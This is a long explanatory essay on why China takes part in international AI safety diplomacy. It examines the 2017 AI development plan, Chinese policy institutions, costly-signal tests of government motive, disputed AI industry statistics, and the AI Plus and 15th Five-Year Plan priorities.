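# Why China Takes Part in AI Safety Diplomacy, and Where AI Sits in Its Technology Strategy

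## Background: how China makes AI policy and how a government's motives can be inferred

Artificial intelligence (AI) is central to China's plans for economic growth, national security and international standing. China also takes an active part in AI safety diplomacy, meaning the talks, declarations and institutions through which governments deal with the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 it joined 28 other countries in founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later, Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026) announced an AI dialogue with the United States and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

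These efforts are in tension with China's ambition to lead the world in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). Its goal was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that argues for international limits on AI. That September Xi urged safeguards at the White House, while President Donald Trump, the leader of China's main rival, resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

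Xi had not simply changed course, since the State Council had already asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2017, in the same plan that set the target for 2030. The US and China have also remained rivals while pursuing diplomacy. In November 2026 Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

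China may take part in AI safety diplomacy because its leaders fear the technology, want influence over the rules, hope for relief from export controls, or want to avoid a military accident. Choosing among these explanations requires some knowledge of what Chinese officials mean by "safety" and which of their documents carry authority.

### One word for safety and security

Much of the diplomacy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The most serious risk under discussion is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

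Chinese officials discuss such risks under the heading of *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm in general and "security" for protection against an adversary, a distinction drawn in Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The choice of English word can therefore change the meaning of a proposal. In July 2025 China's Foreign Ministry called, in English, for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", which MIRI quotes as a sign of willingness to cooperate. A foreign reader will think of accidents and malfunction, and perhaps of shared tests for models that ignore their operators. If the ministry had written "security" instead, the framework could also cover hackers, hostile states and speech that the Communist Party regards as a threat to its rule.

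Translators have rendered the same Chinese word as both "safety" and "security". Huang noticed in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the official English text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety". Huang thought this might reflect a shift to more practical concerns, though a change of translator would explain it just as well. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, faced the same choice when translating a Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services. The standard came with the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but CSET's translators mostly wrote "safety" in the text.

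### Which documents bind whom

Chinese policy documents differ in political weight and in legal force, and a document can have much of one and little of the other.

Decisions of the Party leadership carry the most political weight. Officials at every level have to follow them because the Party controls their careers, but a company cannot normally be fined under a Party decision alone. The Five-Year Plan comes next. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) explains that the plan sets priorities across the economy and shapes budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives for years. A firm that ignores the plan breaks no law, but it may lose public funding to competitors.

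The State Council turns such priorities into work for the bureaucracy by issuing plans and "opinions". In the covering notice to its *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), it told provincial governments, ministries and institutions under direct central control to "carefully implement" the plan. The industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan containing measurable targets, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Opinions can work the same way. A set issued in 2015 on spreading the internet through industry led to the more detailed scheme in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

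Companies' duties mostly come from a different set of documents. Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, distinguishes legislative documents, which are laws passed by the National People's Congress, State Council regulations, and the rules of ministries and local governments, from all others. The interim rules on generative AI, which regulators published in July 2023 (The Wire China, *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World*, 2023), are ministry rules. Agencies also issue many lesser "regulatory documents". These bind the public too, but in 2018 the State Council barred agencies from using them to create licences or penalties without a basis in law.

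Technical standards and guidance rank lowest, and many standards are formally voluntary. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it matters because officials are likely to turn its contents into binding standards and regulatory tools, and to do so faster than American officials would.

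A low-ranking policy document can still have a strong effect. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a company must file a model with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model in China. Failing a technical standard can therefore stop a developer from launching a product, which a Five-Year Plan could not do directly.

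A directive's wording matters as well as its rank. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, collected 337,056 central directives from 1949 to 2023 and sorted their passages by whether they prohibit or authorise action, demand results under pressure, urge flexible experiment, or are plainly ambiguous. The classification builds on work by the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, a co-author, who argues that Beijing deliberately mixes clear and vague orders so that local governments can improvise. If so, a vague sentence about AI risk may be a sincere invitation to experiment, though it is still weaker evidence of resolve than a prohibition.

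The main bodies are these:

- The Politburo and Central Committee of the Communist Party set the overall direction.
- The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws and approves the Five-Year Plan.
- The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, issues regulations and national plans.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and oversees computing infrastructure and data policy.
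- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes plans for the AI industry.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology promotes research.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.
- TC260, which works under the CAC, drafts technical standards.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China's positions abroad.
- The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces.
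- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) serves abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### Main steps, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council issues the 2017 plan | DigiChina |
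| 2021 | China joins a UNESCO declaration on AI | Huang |
| November 2022 | Foreign Ministry submits a paper on AI ethics in Geneva | Huang |
| July 2023 | Regulators publish interim rules on generative AI | The Wire China |
| July 2023 | China's ambassador addresses the UN Security Council on AI risk | MIRI |
| October 2023 | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Huang |
| November 2023 | China and the United States sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | MIRI |
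| May 2024 | Chinese and US officials hold their first formal AI talks, in Geneva | Both governments' statements |
| September 2024 | TC260 publishes its first AI Safety Governance Framework | Sheehan and Singer |
| November 2024 | Xi and President Joe Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons | MIRI |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign AI safety commitments | China Media Project |
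| February 2025 | CnAISDA begins work | MIRI |
| April 2025 | Xi speaks on AI at a Politburo study session | AI Safety in China |
| July 2025 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan | China Media Project |
| August 2025 | Government sets out AI Plus, its policy of spreading AI through the economy | AI Safety in China |
| September 2025 | TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework | Sheehan and Singer |
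| March 2026 | China publishes the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030 | AI Safety in China |
| July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries found WAICO | Xinhua |
| September 2026 | TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework | MIRI |
| September 2026 | China and the United States agree on an AI dialogue and incident channel | Xinhua |
| November 2026 | Xi and Trump agree on human involvement in military AI decisions, by the US account | AsiaOne |

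### Four tests of motive

A government that only wants to look responsible will say much the same things as one that is truly worried. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that would hurt a government that does not mean what it says. An act separates sincere governments from insincere ones only if an insincere government would lose more by it than it would gain from being believed, while a sincere government would still find the loss acceptable.

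Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly, and a CSET policy brief applies them to AI. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It bears sunk costs when it commits resources at the outset, for instance by setting up licensing and registration for algorithms. Installment costs begin later and recur, as with continuous checks on how data centres use their chips. Reducible costs start high, but the government can recover some of them over time; one of CSET's examples is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

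A promise can fail to reassure other countries even when it involves a real sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States might reassure its rivals, gives two reasons that also apply to China. First, a country may keep its word while it is weak and break it once AI has made it strong enough to ignore the penalty. Second, its intentions may change, because leaders are replaced and people in office change their minds. Chinese restraint in 2026, when US export controls limit the country's access to the best chips, is thus uncertain evidence of what China would do with a clear lead. A refusal to show restraint does not prove bad faith either, because real restraint usually requires even an honest government to give something up.

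A government's motives can be inferred by checking whether an act requires it to give something up, whether its conduct at home matches the act, whom it sends to negotiate, and what it refuses. The choice of negotiator matters because a diplomat can promise more meetings, but only someone with authority over laboratories or weapons can promise to change them. Refusals are informative because they lose the government goodwill and show where some other interest outweighs the one it professes.

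A speech at the United Nations binds a government less than a limit on its own companies does. MIRI records that in July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The speech committed China to little. Zhang named no deadline, no inspector and no model that China would stop, and he had no authority over Chinese laboratories. He also didn't have to refuse anything, because he could choose his own subjects. He used part of the speech to attack "a certain developed country" that sought "technological hegemony", which Huang reads as a reference to US chip controls.

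The filing system for AI models does far better on these tests. According to China Media Project, companies have to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and refresh them at least monthly, which takes staff and time in a competitive market. The officials in charge can refuse a launch, and the system shows how Beijing acts at home. Violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity and social stability, come first on the list of risks. The burden Beijing imposes is therefore good evidence that it cares about controlling what chatbots tell people, but much weaker evidence that it worries about the runaway systems in Zhang's speech. Stronger evidence of that worry would be Beijing holding back a commercially valuable model because it had failed a test for loss of control. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) also says it is unclear how closely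 companies rushing out new models will follow the standards.

The tests can also give conflicting results. In September 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, in talks that left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks were part of consultations on economic and trade issues (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Using a trade channel suggests bargaining, although Washington also had a say in the channel. But Beijing agreed to an incident channel within a week, without chip relief having been discussed in Manhattan, which is evidence against the view that China discusses safety only to get chips.

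Governments often have more than one motive for a policy. Hosting WAICO may help to reduce risks and also give China influence over other members, and Beijing need not rank the two. "China" is also shorthand for many people, who can support the same policy wording for different reasons. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* found that the country's AI rules grew out of work by mid-level officials, academics, journalists, technologists and company researchers, with only occasional guidance from the top.

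Official texts alone are not enough to distinguish these motives, partly because they are written for more than one audience. TC260 published its 2025 framework with an English translation and tied it to Xi's global initiative, but launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event. Sheehan and Singer concluded that it was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, based on the text and on how officials had used the previous version. Signatures also need to be checked against conduct, because they can mislead about what a government does. In 2021 China joined a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance, which, as Huang points out, would have banned China's own practices.

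## The 2017 plan: how AI became a national priority

The 2017 plan is unusually good evidence of what China's leaders want from AI, because the State Council wrote it mainly for its own ministries and provinces. The plan also predates the broad US controls on advanced chips, imposed in October 2022, and Xi's global initiative, announced in 2023, so the State Council was not writing to bargain over the controls or promote the initiative.

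Chinese planners had promoted AI before, in a 2015 internet scheme and a 2016 three-year programme, but the 2017 plan was the first to set national goals for it up to 2030. Xi then backed it personally. He mentioned AI in his report to the Party Congress that October, and two books on AI were visible on his shelf during his New Year's broadcast, as Triolo and Goodrich noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

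### Why the State Council wanted AI

The State Council began the plan with competition between countries. It described AI as "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" (DigiChina's translation) and said the main developed countries were already using it to become more competitive and more secure. It said China's own position had grown "more complex", so the country had to plan AI at the national level and seize the initiative.

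The next reason was economic growth, which had slowed after the boom decades to what officials called a "new normal". The plan presented AI as a potential "new engine" for the economy and predicted that it would change production, distribution and consumption, and create whole industries.

The plan also presented AI as a way to help the state govern. China faced an ageing population and environmental limits, and the plan said AI could improve schools, hospitals, courts and city services. The same paragraph combined this case for public welfare with one for political control. It said AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help to maintain social stability, a role it called "irreplaceable". The plan's detailed tasks included work on video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products".

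The opening list has no separate paragraph on national defence, but the rest of the plan refers to it repeatedly. The State Council made the integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence the plan's main theme, and it wanted civilian research to support military command, simulation and equipment. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who had also translated the plan, warned foreign readers in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* against fixating on its military content. They thought that Beijing cared most about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, and that military modernisation was one goal among several.

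The plan claimed that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. But it acknowledged that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other areas, and that its supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand". Triolo and Goodrich found that the government's early efforts concentrated on two of these gaps, theory and chips. Beijing therefore saw its dependence on foreign chips as a problem five years before Washington restricted China's access to them.

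### Three steps to 2030

The State Council divided its goals into three steps, each with one target for technology, two for the size of the industry and one for rules.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Above 150 billion yuan | Above 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, and regulations in some areas |
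| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Above 400 billion yuan | Above 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; capacity for "security assessment and control" |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China is the primary AI innovation centre | Above 1 trillion yuan | Above 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

At the exchange rate of early 2018, a trillion yuan was about 160 billion dollars. Only the industry targets have numbers, and even these are imprecise, because the State Council never defined "core industry" or said how to separate it from "related industries."

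### How officials turned the plan into projects

MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) calls the plan a "wish list". Beijing told local officials what it wanted and left them to choose which items to deliver. The paper argues that the plan therefore worked differently from China's high-speed railway, which central officials designed and state companies built. The plan's strategic goals fill about 530 words in English, while its list of tasks runs to 6,704 and includes maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Creemers also compared the plan to a list of wishes, "a Santa's list", but he meant it as a criticism, because he saw little in it about how to achieve the goals except by spending money.

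According to MacroPolo, the plan gave local officials a career incentive to pursue AI. The Party evaluates and promotes these officials, and after the State Council had endorsed AI so publicly, an ambitious mayor could use AI projects to stand out. The Party does not publish its scoring criteria, so this is an inference, though local behaviour in the plan's first months fits it. A branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing announced an AI venture fund of 8 billion yuan and offered research subsidies of 5 million yuan to each firm that moved in. MacroPolo expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and thought that central leaders had accepted this trade-off.

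The science ministry led a new office to carry out the plan, with 15 other agencies taking part. According to Triolo and Goodrich, three military organisations also had seats in the office. An advisory committee included academics, military specialists and executives from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, four companies the ministry had named as a "national team". Creemers and colleagues pointed out that the ministry had its own reasons to promote the plan: it was losing influence, and the plan tied AI to nearly every programme it ran.

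The industry ministry turned the plan's goals into product specifications. Its action plan for 2018–2020, also translated by DigiChina, called for facial recognition that would detect more than 97 per cent of faces in complex moving scenes, speech recognition in Chinese with 96 per cent accuracy, and chips capable of 128 trillion operations a second. Provinces followed with their own documents. In May 2018, ten months after the State Council issued its plan, Jiangsu's industry officials sent implementing opinions to every city in the province, citing both the State Council's plan and the ministry's as the reason (Jiangsu Economic and Information Technology Commission's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018)).

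Central research money was modest by comparison. The science ministry's call for proposals for 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, offered 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks under the plan's flagship project. The Nanjing fund would be about fourteen times as large if the zone raised all of it. Applicants to the ministry's call also had to find matching funds in three of the four research areas. For each yuan of state money, they needed at least one yuan for chips and sensors and at least two for shared technologies and applications.

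### Did the plan change behaviour?

The plan's clearest effect was on local governments. Shanghai published an implementation plan in November 2017, and a high-tech zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Several other cities and provinces issued AI policies within months. Jiangsu's document cites the national plan as the reason for its policy, and such direct evidence of cause is rare.

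The plan's effect on companies is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how much Chinese firms would have spent without it. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had invested in AI well before July 2017, and investors were also putting large sums into AI in other countries at the time. Triolo and Goodrich concluded that the government was "riding a wave" of private development, and they doubted that some of the official activity mattered much. A new AI park in Beijing's Mentougou district seemed to have no major resources behind it. Industry alliances like the one the planning commission launched that October, with more than 200 member companies, had a mixed record in other sectors. Earlier national campaigns for the "internet of things" and "big data" had faded.

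However, the 2017 plan has had a lasting influence on policy. When the State Council issued its AI Plus document in August 2025, Sheehan still ranked the 2017 plan above it in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* and expected the newer document to set off the same chain of follow-on policies. The Carnegie Endowment describes AI Plus as a return to an approach that Beijing regards as proven, in which the central government starts by sending a clear signal of demand. The 2017 plan's main effect was therefore probably on what officials did and funded, and there is much less evidence that it made Chinese companies better at AI.

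### The clauses on risk and diplomacy

The State Council raised the risks of AI near the start of the plan, after discussing competition, growth and social benefits. It warned that AI might change employment, disrupt the law, violate privacy and create problems in international relations. It concluded that China had to develop the technology vigorously while keeping it "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese word for "safe" here is *anquan*, which the translators translated as "security" in the 2025 goal of security assessment.

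Most of the detail comes much later, in a part called "Guarantee measures", whose stated purpose is the "healthy and rapid development of AI in China". The first measure is to write laws and ethical norms that "promote the development of AI". The system for supervising AI security is in the same part, along with tax relief, open data, technical standards, patents, worker training and science lessons for the public.

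Under that system, officials were to study AI's effects on national security and official secrets, set up an early-warning mechanism, and evaluate how complex, risky, uncertain and interpretable AI products were. They were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The State Council also wanted tougher discipline for data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct. But it did not name any evaluation result that would require a developer to stop, and it did not make any research goal wait for an evaluation.

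The plan comes closest to mentioning loss of control under laws and ethics, where the State Council promised that China would take part in global governance and do more research on problems that countries share, "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". It did not explain "robot alienation", which may refer to machines that no longer serve human purposes. In Marxist writing, though, "alienation" means that people become estranged from their work and from each other, and a Party-trained drafter would know that sense. The clause shows that someone involved in drafting the plan thought a problem of this kind deserved joint study in 2017, but it would be a stretch to read it as an early warning about the frontier AI of the 2020s.

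The drafters presented regulation as a support for growth, and gave officials no instructions for cases where the two conflict. This is some evidence that growth was the higher priority, but weak evidence about whether they were sincere about safety, because almost anything in a development plan would be presented as a means to development. Creemers also thought that the drafters had included some phrases only to placate agencies whose consent they needed, and an outsider cannot tell whether the safety clauses are among them. His co-authors Triolo and Webster were more impressed, and called the attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

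China's later conduct is a better guide to its priorities than the layout of the 2017 plan's chapters. By 2025 China had built a capacity to assess AI models through its filing system, although that system puts political content first. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that growth and control have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance shifts in cycles depending on how leaders rate the country's technology and economy. If so, the plan's order of priorities was never permanent.

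The call for new international bodies appears in a different part of the plan, on resources. There the State Council encouraged Chinese AI firms to buy foreign companies and open research centres abroad, and wanted AI to spread quickly through the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It then proposed to "promote the establishment of international AI organizations" and to draw up international standards jointly. In the section on standards, it asked Chinese companies to lead such work and treated exporting standards as a way to sell AI products overseas.

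China founded WAICO nine years later. Xinhua reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but the wish for an organisation predates the initiative. The 2017 wording is still too loose to count as a blueprint. The plan's next sentence is about industry associations and alliances, so the wording may refer to technical or trade bodies rather than an organisation of governments.

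Two of the proposed motives for China's diplomacy already appear in the 2017 plan. It covers concern about shared risks under law and ethics, and influence over rules under resources and standards. Chip controls did not yet exist, so neither motive can have begun as an attempt to get them relaxed. The State Council backed the pursuit of influence with acquisitions, research centres and help for exporters, but attached nothing comparable to the joint study of risk.

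### Has China already met the 2030 target?

In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced that China's core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026)). The State Council's 2017 plan had set a target of 1 trillion yuan by 2030. China appears to have met that target five years early, if the two figures measure the same thing.

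The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under Li's ministry, gives an estimate of the same size. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) breaks it down into applications (55 per cent), underlying infrastructure (38 per cent), and models and software frameworks (only 7 per cent). TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) attributes the growth in applications in 2024 to smartphones, computers and connected vehicles with AI features. A good part of the industry's measured size may therefore come from sales of devices that people would have bought anyway.

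Leaving out applications would reduce the 2025 figure to about 540 billion yuan, which is still above the 2025 target but only just over half of the 2030 one. Whether to leave them out is a matter of judgement, because the State Council never said whether they belonged to the core. It did list smartphones, wearable devices and self-driving vehicles among the "new AI industries" it wanted to develop, which favours a broad count.

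CAICT seems to have counted the same way in 2024 and 2025. TechNode reports CAICT's 2024 revenue figures for each of the three segments. Applying the published 2025 growth rates to those figures gives a total of about 1.27 trillion yuan, which matches the announced result.

Estimates of the size of China's AI industry in 2023 differ. CAICT's annual report on the industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), puts the core industry above 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 per cent, which implies roughly 726 billion for 2023. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, June 2024) gives 578.4 billion for that year. The figure implied by CAICT's report is about a quarter higher, which could reflect better data or a wider definition.

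Figures from around 2020 disagree far more. A vice minister put the core AI industry at 51 billion yuan in 2019 (Xinhua, *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019*, 2020). A research centre under CAICT estimated the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1 per cent from 2019 (Xinhua, 2021). That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, about five times the vice minister's figure.

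Whether China met its first target, 150 billion yuan by 2020, depends on which figure one accepts. CAICT's centre put the industry at twice the target. The Internet Society of China had forecast 71 billion, less than half of it (Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019)). China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020) reported another vice minister's figure of 77 billion for the first half of 2020, and an equal second half would have taken the total just past the target. The number of AI companies also looks odd, as it appears to fall from 3,341 at the end of 2018, on the Internet Society's count, to a little over 2,600 a year later, on the ministry's.

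The evidence that China met the second target, a core industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025, is stronger. Ma's *China to accelerate AI industry policies* (2023) reports that the ministry put the figure at 500 billion yuan by July 2023, and all later counts are higher.

The broadest count comes from CCID, another research institute under the industry ministry. Invest in China's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* gives CCID's figure as 4.77 trillion yuan, apparently for 2025. That is about four times CAICT's figure, although both institutes use the word "core". Statisticians and policymakers evidently had no single definition when the minister announced the 1.2 trillion yuan figure. By August 2026, CAICT had led the drafting of two industry standards meant to provide one, covering what counts as the AI sector and as an AI company.

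The target for related industries gives another reason for caution. In March 2026 the head of the planning commission, Zheng Shanjie, predicted that AI-related industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030 (Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026)). The State Council chose the same figure in its 2017 plan, which assumed that related industries would be ten times the size of the core in 2030. At that ratio, a core of 1.2 trillion should already have come with about 12 trillion of related business, but Zheng's forecast implied that related industries had not yet reached 10 trillion. Perhaps AI has spread through other industries more slowly than the planners expected, or today's "core" includes sales that they would have called "related".

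By CAICT's current count, China's core AI industry has already passed the 2030 figure, but no one can show that it has met the target as the State Council understood it in 2017. Progress towards the larger goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre is even harder to judge, because that goal has no number attached. MacroPolo predicted in 2018 that a wish list would work better for the economic goals than for the scientific ones, because governments can speed up the use of a proven technology but cannot order a breakthrough. The plan's flagship research project gives some support to this prediction, since the five fields it concentrated on included swarm intelligence and the blending of human and machine intelligence, but not large language models.

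## From research leadership to economy-wide use: AI Plus, self-reliance and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Two developments after 2017 changed what China's leaders wanted from AI. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and power today's chatbots, became the centre of the field, and the United States began to cut Chinese companies off from advanced technology. Washington imposed sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, four years before the chip rules of 2022. Within weeks of the sanctions, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", as Graylin, Triolo and colleagues recount in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), their notes from an AI conference in Shanghai. China responded by pursuing self-reliance, which means making chips, software and other key technology at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off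 supply.

*AI Safety in China* finds that the 2021–2025 Five-Year Plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, while the 2026–2030 plan focuses on putting it to productive use. Xi set that direction in April 2025, the State Council set numerical targets for it in August, and the National People's Congress adopted the new plan in March 2026.

### Xi's instructions to the Politburo

About every six weeks, the Politburo holds a study session on a single subject, with a lecture from an outside expert and a speech by Xi. The session on 25 April 2025 was its first on AI since October 2018. The headline of the state media summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), mentions self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications.

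Xi said that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in AI. He told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build these into an "autonomously controllable" system. He also admitted that China was behind in places, telling officials to "face disparities head-on". Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, interpreted the passage on chips as more bad news for Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips.

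Xi listed China's strengths as abundant data, an unmatched industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. Apart from data, these help more with using AI than with inventing it. The summary of his speech doesn't mention giant training runs or the American lead, which a leader might have emphasized if he believed that the first country to build human-level AI would win everything. But the summary is two pages of edited text, so its omissions are weak evidence. Late in the speech, after discussing chips, industry, money and education, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for global rules "at an early date".

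### What the 90 per cent target measures

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) divides AI Plus into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The proposed uses include crop breeding, virtual teachers, companionship for the elderly and supervision of public tenders. The supporting measures vary widely in scale, from AI chips, very large computing clusters and long-term state capital to university course credit for contributions to open-source software.

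The document's best-known target is an adoption rate of more than 90 per cent by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents", in CSET's translation. The interim target for 2027 is 70 per cent. Smart terminal devices include connected cars, phones and computers with AI features, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. SESEC, a European standards project in China, uses slightly broader wording in its summary, *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, which refers to "AI applications such as intelligent terminals and agents".

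Neither wording defines the target as a share of the economy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described the goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy", a much larger claim. China could pass 90 per cent on a count of phones while most of its factories worked as before. The State Council also never said whether the percentage refers to people, households or firms, or how often someone must use an agent to count as having adopted it.

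In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats the figures as aspirations and notes that sectoral and provincial plans supply the detail. As with the 2017 plan, success will be hard to judge in 2030.

### AI among the priorities of the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AI far more often than the 14th did. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions, up from six. AI Safety in China counts only 30 in the new plan, presumably using a narrower rule. Triolo, another contributor to the *Forum*, thinks AI is no longer one priority sector among many but "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation.

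The plan's headline indicators support a more modest reading. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English text from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 of them, and none measures AI. The closest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. That indicator is "anticipatory", not binding. The binding indicators cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy, so a provincial governor could fall short of Beijing's expectations on AI and still meet every binding target.

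AI also competes for attention with other technologies that Beijing considers strategic.

| Technology | Place in the plan | What planners want |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | First on the list for "decisive breakthroughs"; first of ten new industries | Better advanced manufacturing, fast processors, dense memory |
| Advanced manufacturing | Machine tools and instruments are on the same breakthrough list | High-end computer-controlled tools; factories that use AI throughout |
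| AI | First of eight frontier sciences; the main subject of the part on digital development | AI chips and software, new model designs, use across the economy |
| Quantum technology | Second of eight frontier sciences; an industry of the future | A communication network linking space and ground; error-tolerant computers |
| Robotics and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) | Second of ten new industries; an industry of the future | Shared training sites, models for robots, humanoid robots on sale |
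| Nuclear fusion | Third of eight frontier sciences; an industry of the future | Experiments with burning plasma; progress towards engineering |

Planners reserve their most urgent language, a promise of "unconventional measures", for chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list. It appears in the next section of the plan, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a frontier where China should speed up research. This is probably because planners see chips as the weakness a foreign government can exploit, and AI as a technology that already works well enough to spread.

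### From chips to productivity

The plan assumes that domestic chips will provide the computing power developers use to train and run models, that companies and public agencies will put those models to work, and that output per worker will rise as a result. If one step fails, the later ones weaken.

Beijing is spending most visibly on the first link. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans to give semiconductor companies up to 500 billion yuan (about 60 billion euros) in additional subsidies. The state is also trying to create customers. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when agencies compare bids. He adds that energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that run Chinese AI chips.

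Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that Huawei's AI processors were still roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese developers still train their most capable models largely on Nvidia-class hardware, which they access through partners outside China. To compensate for its weaker chips, Huawei joins up to 8,192 of them into a single system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Graylin thinks this can speed up training but does much less to reduce the cost of running a finished model. That is a problem for AI Plus, because putting agents in every office requires running models constantly and cheaply.

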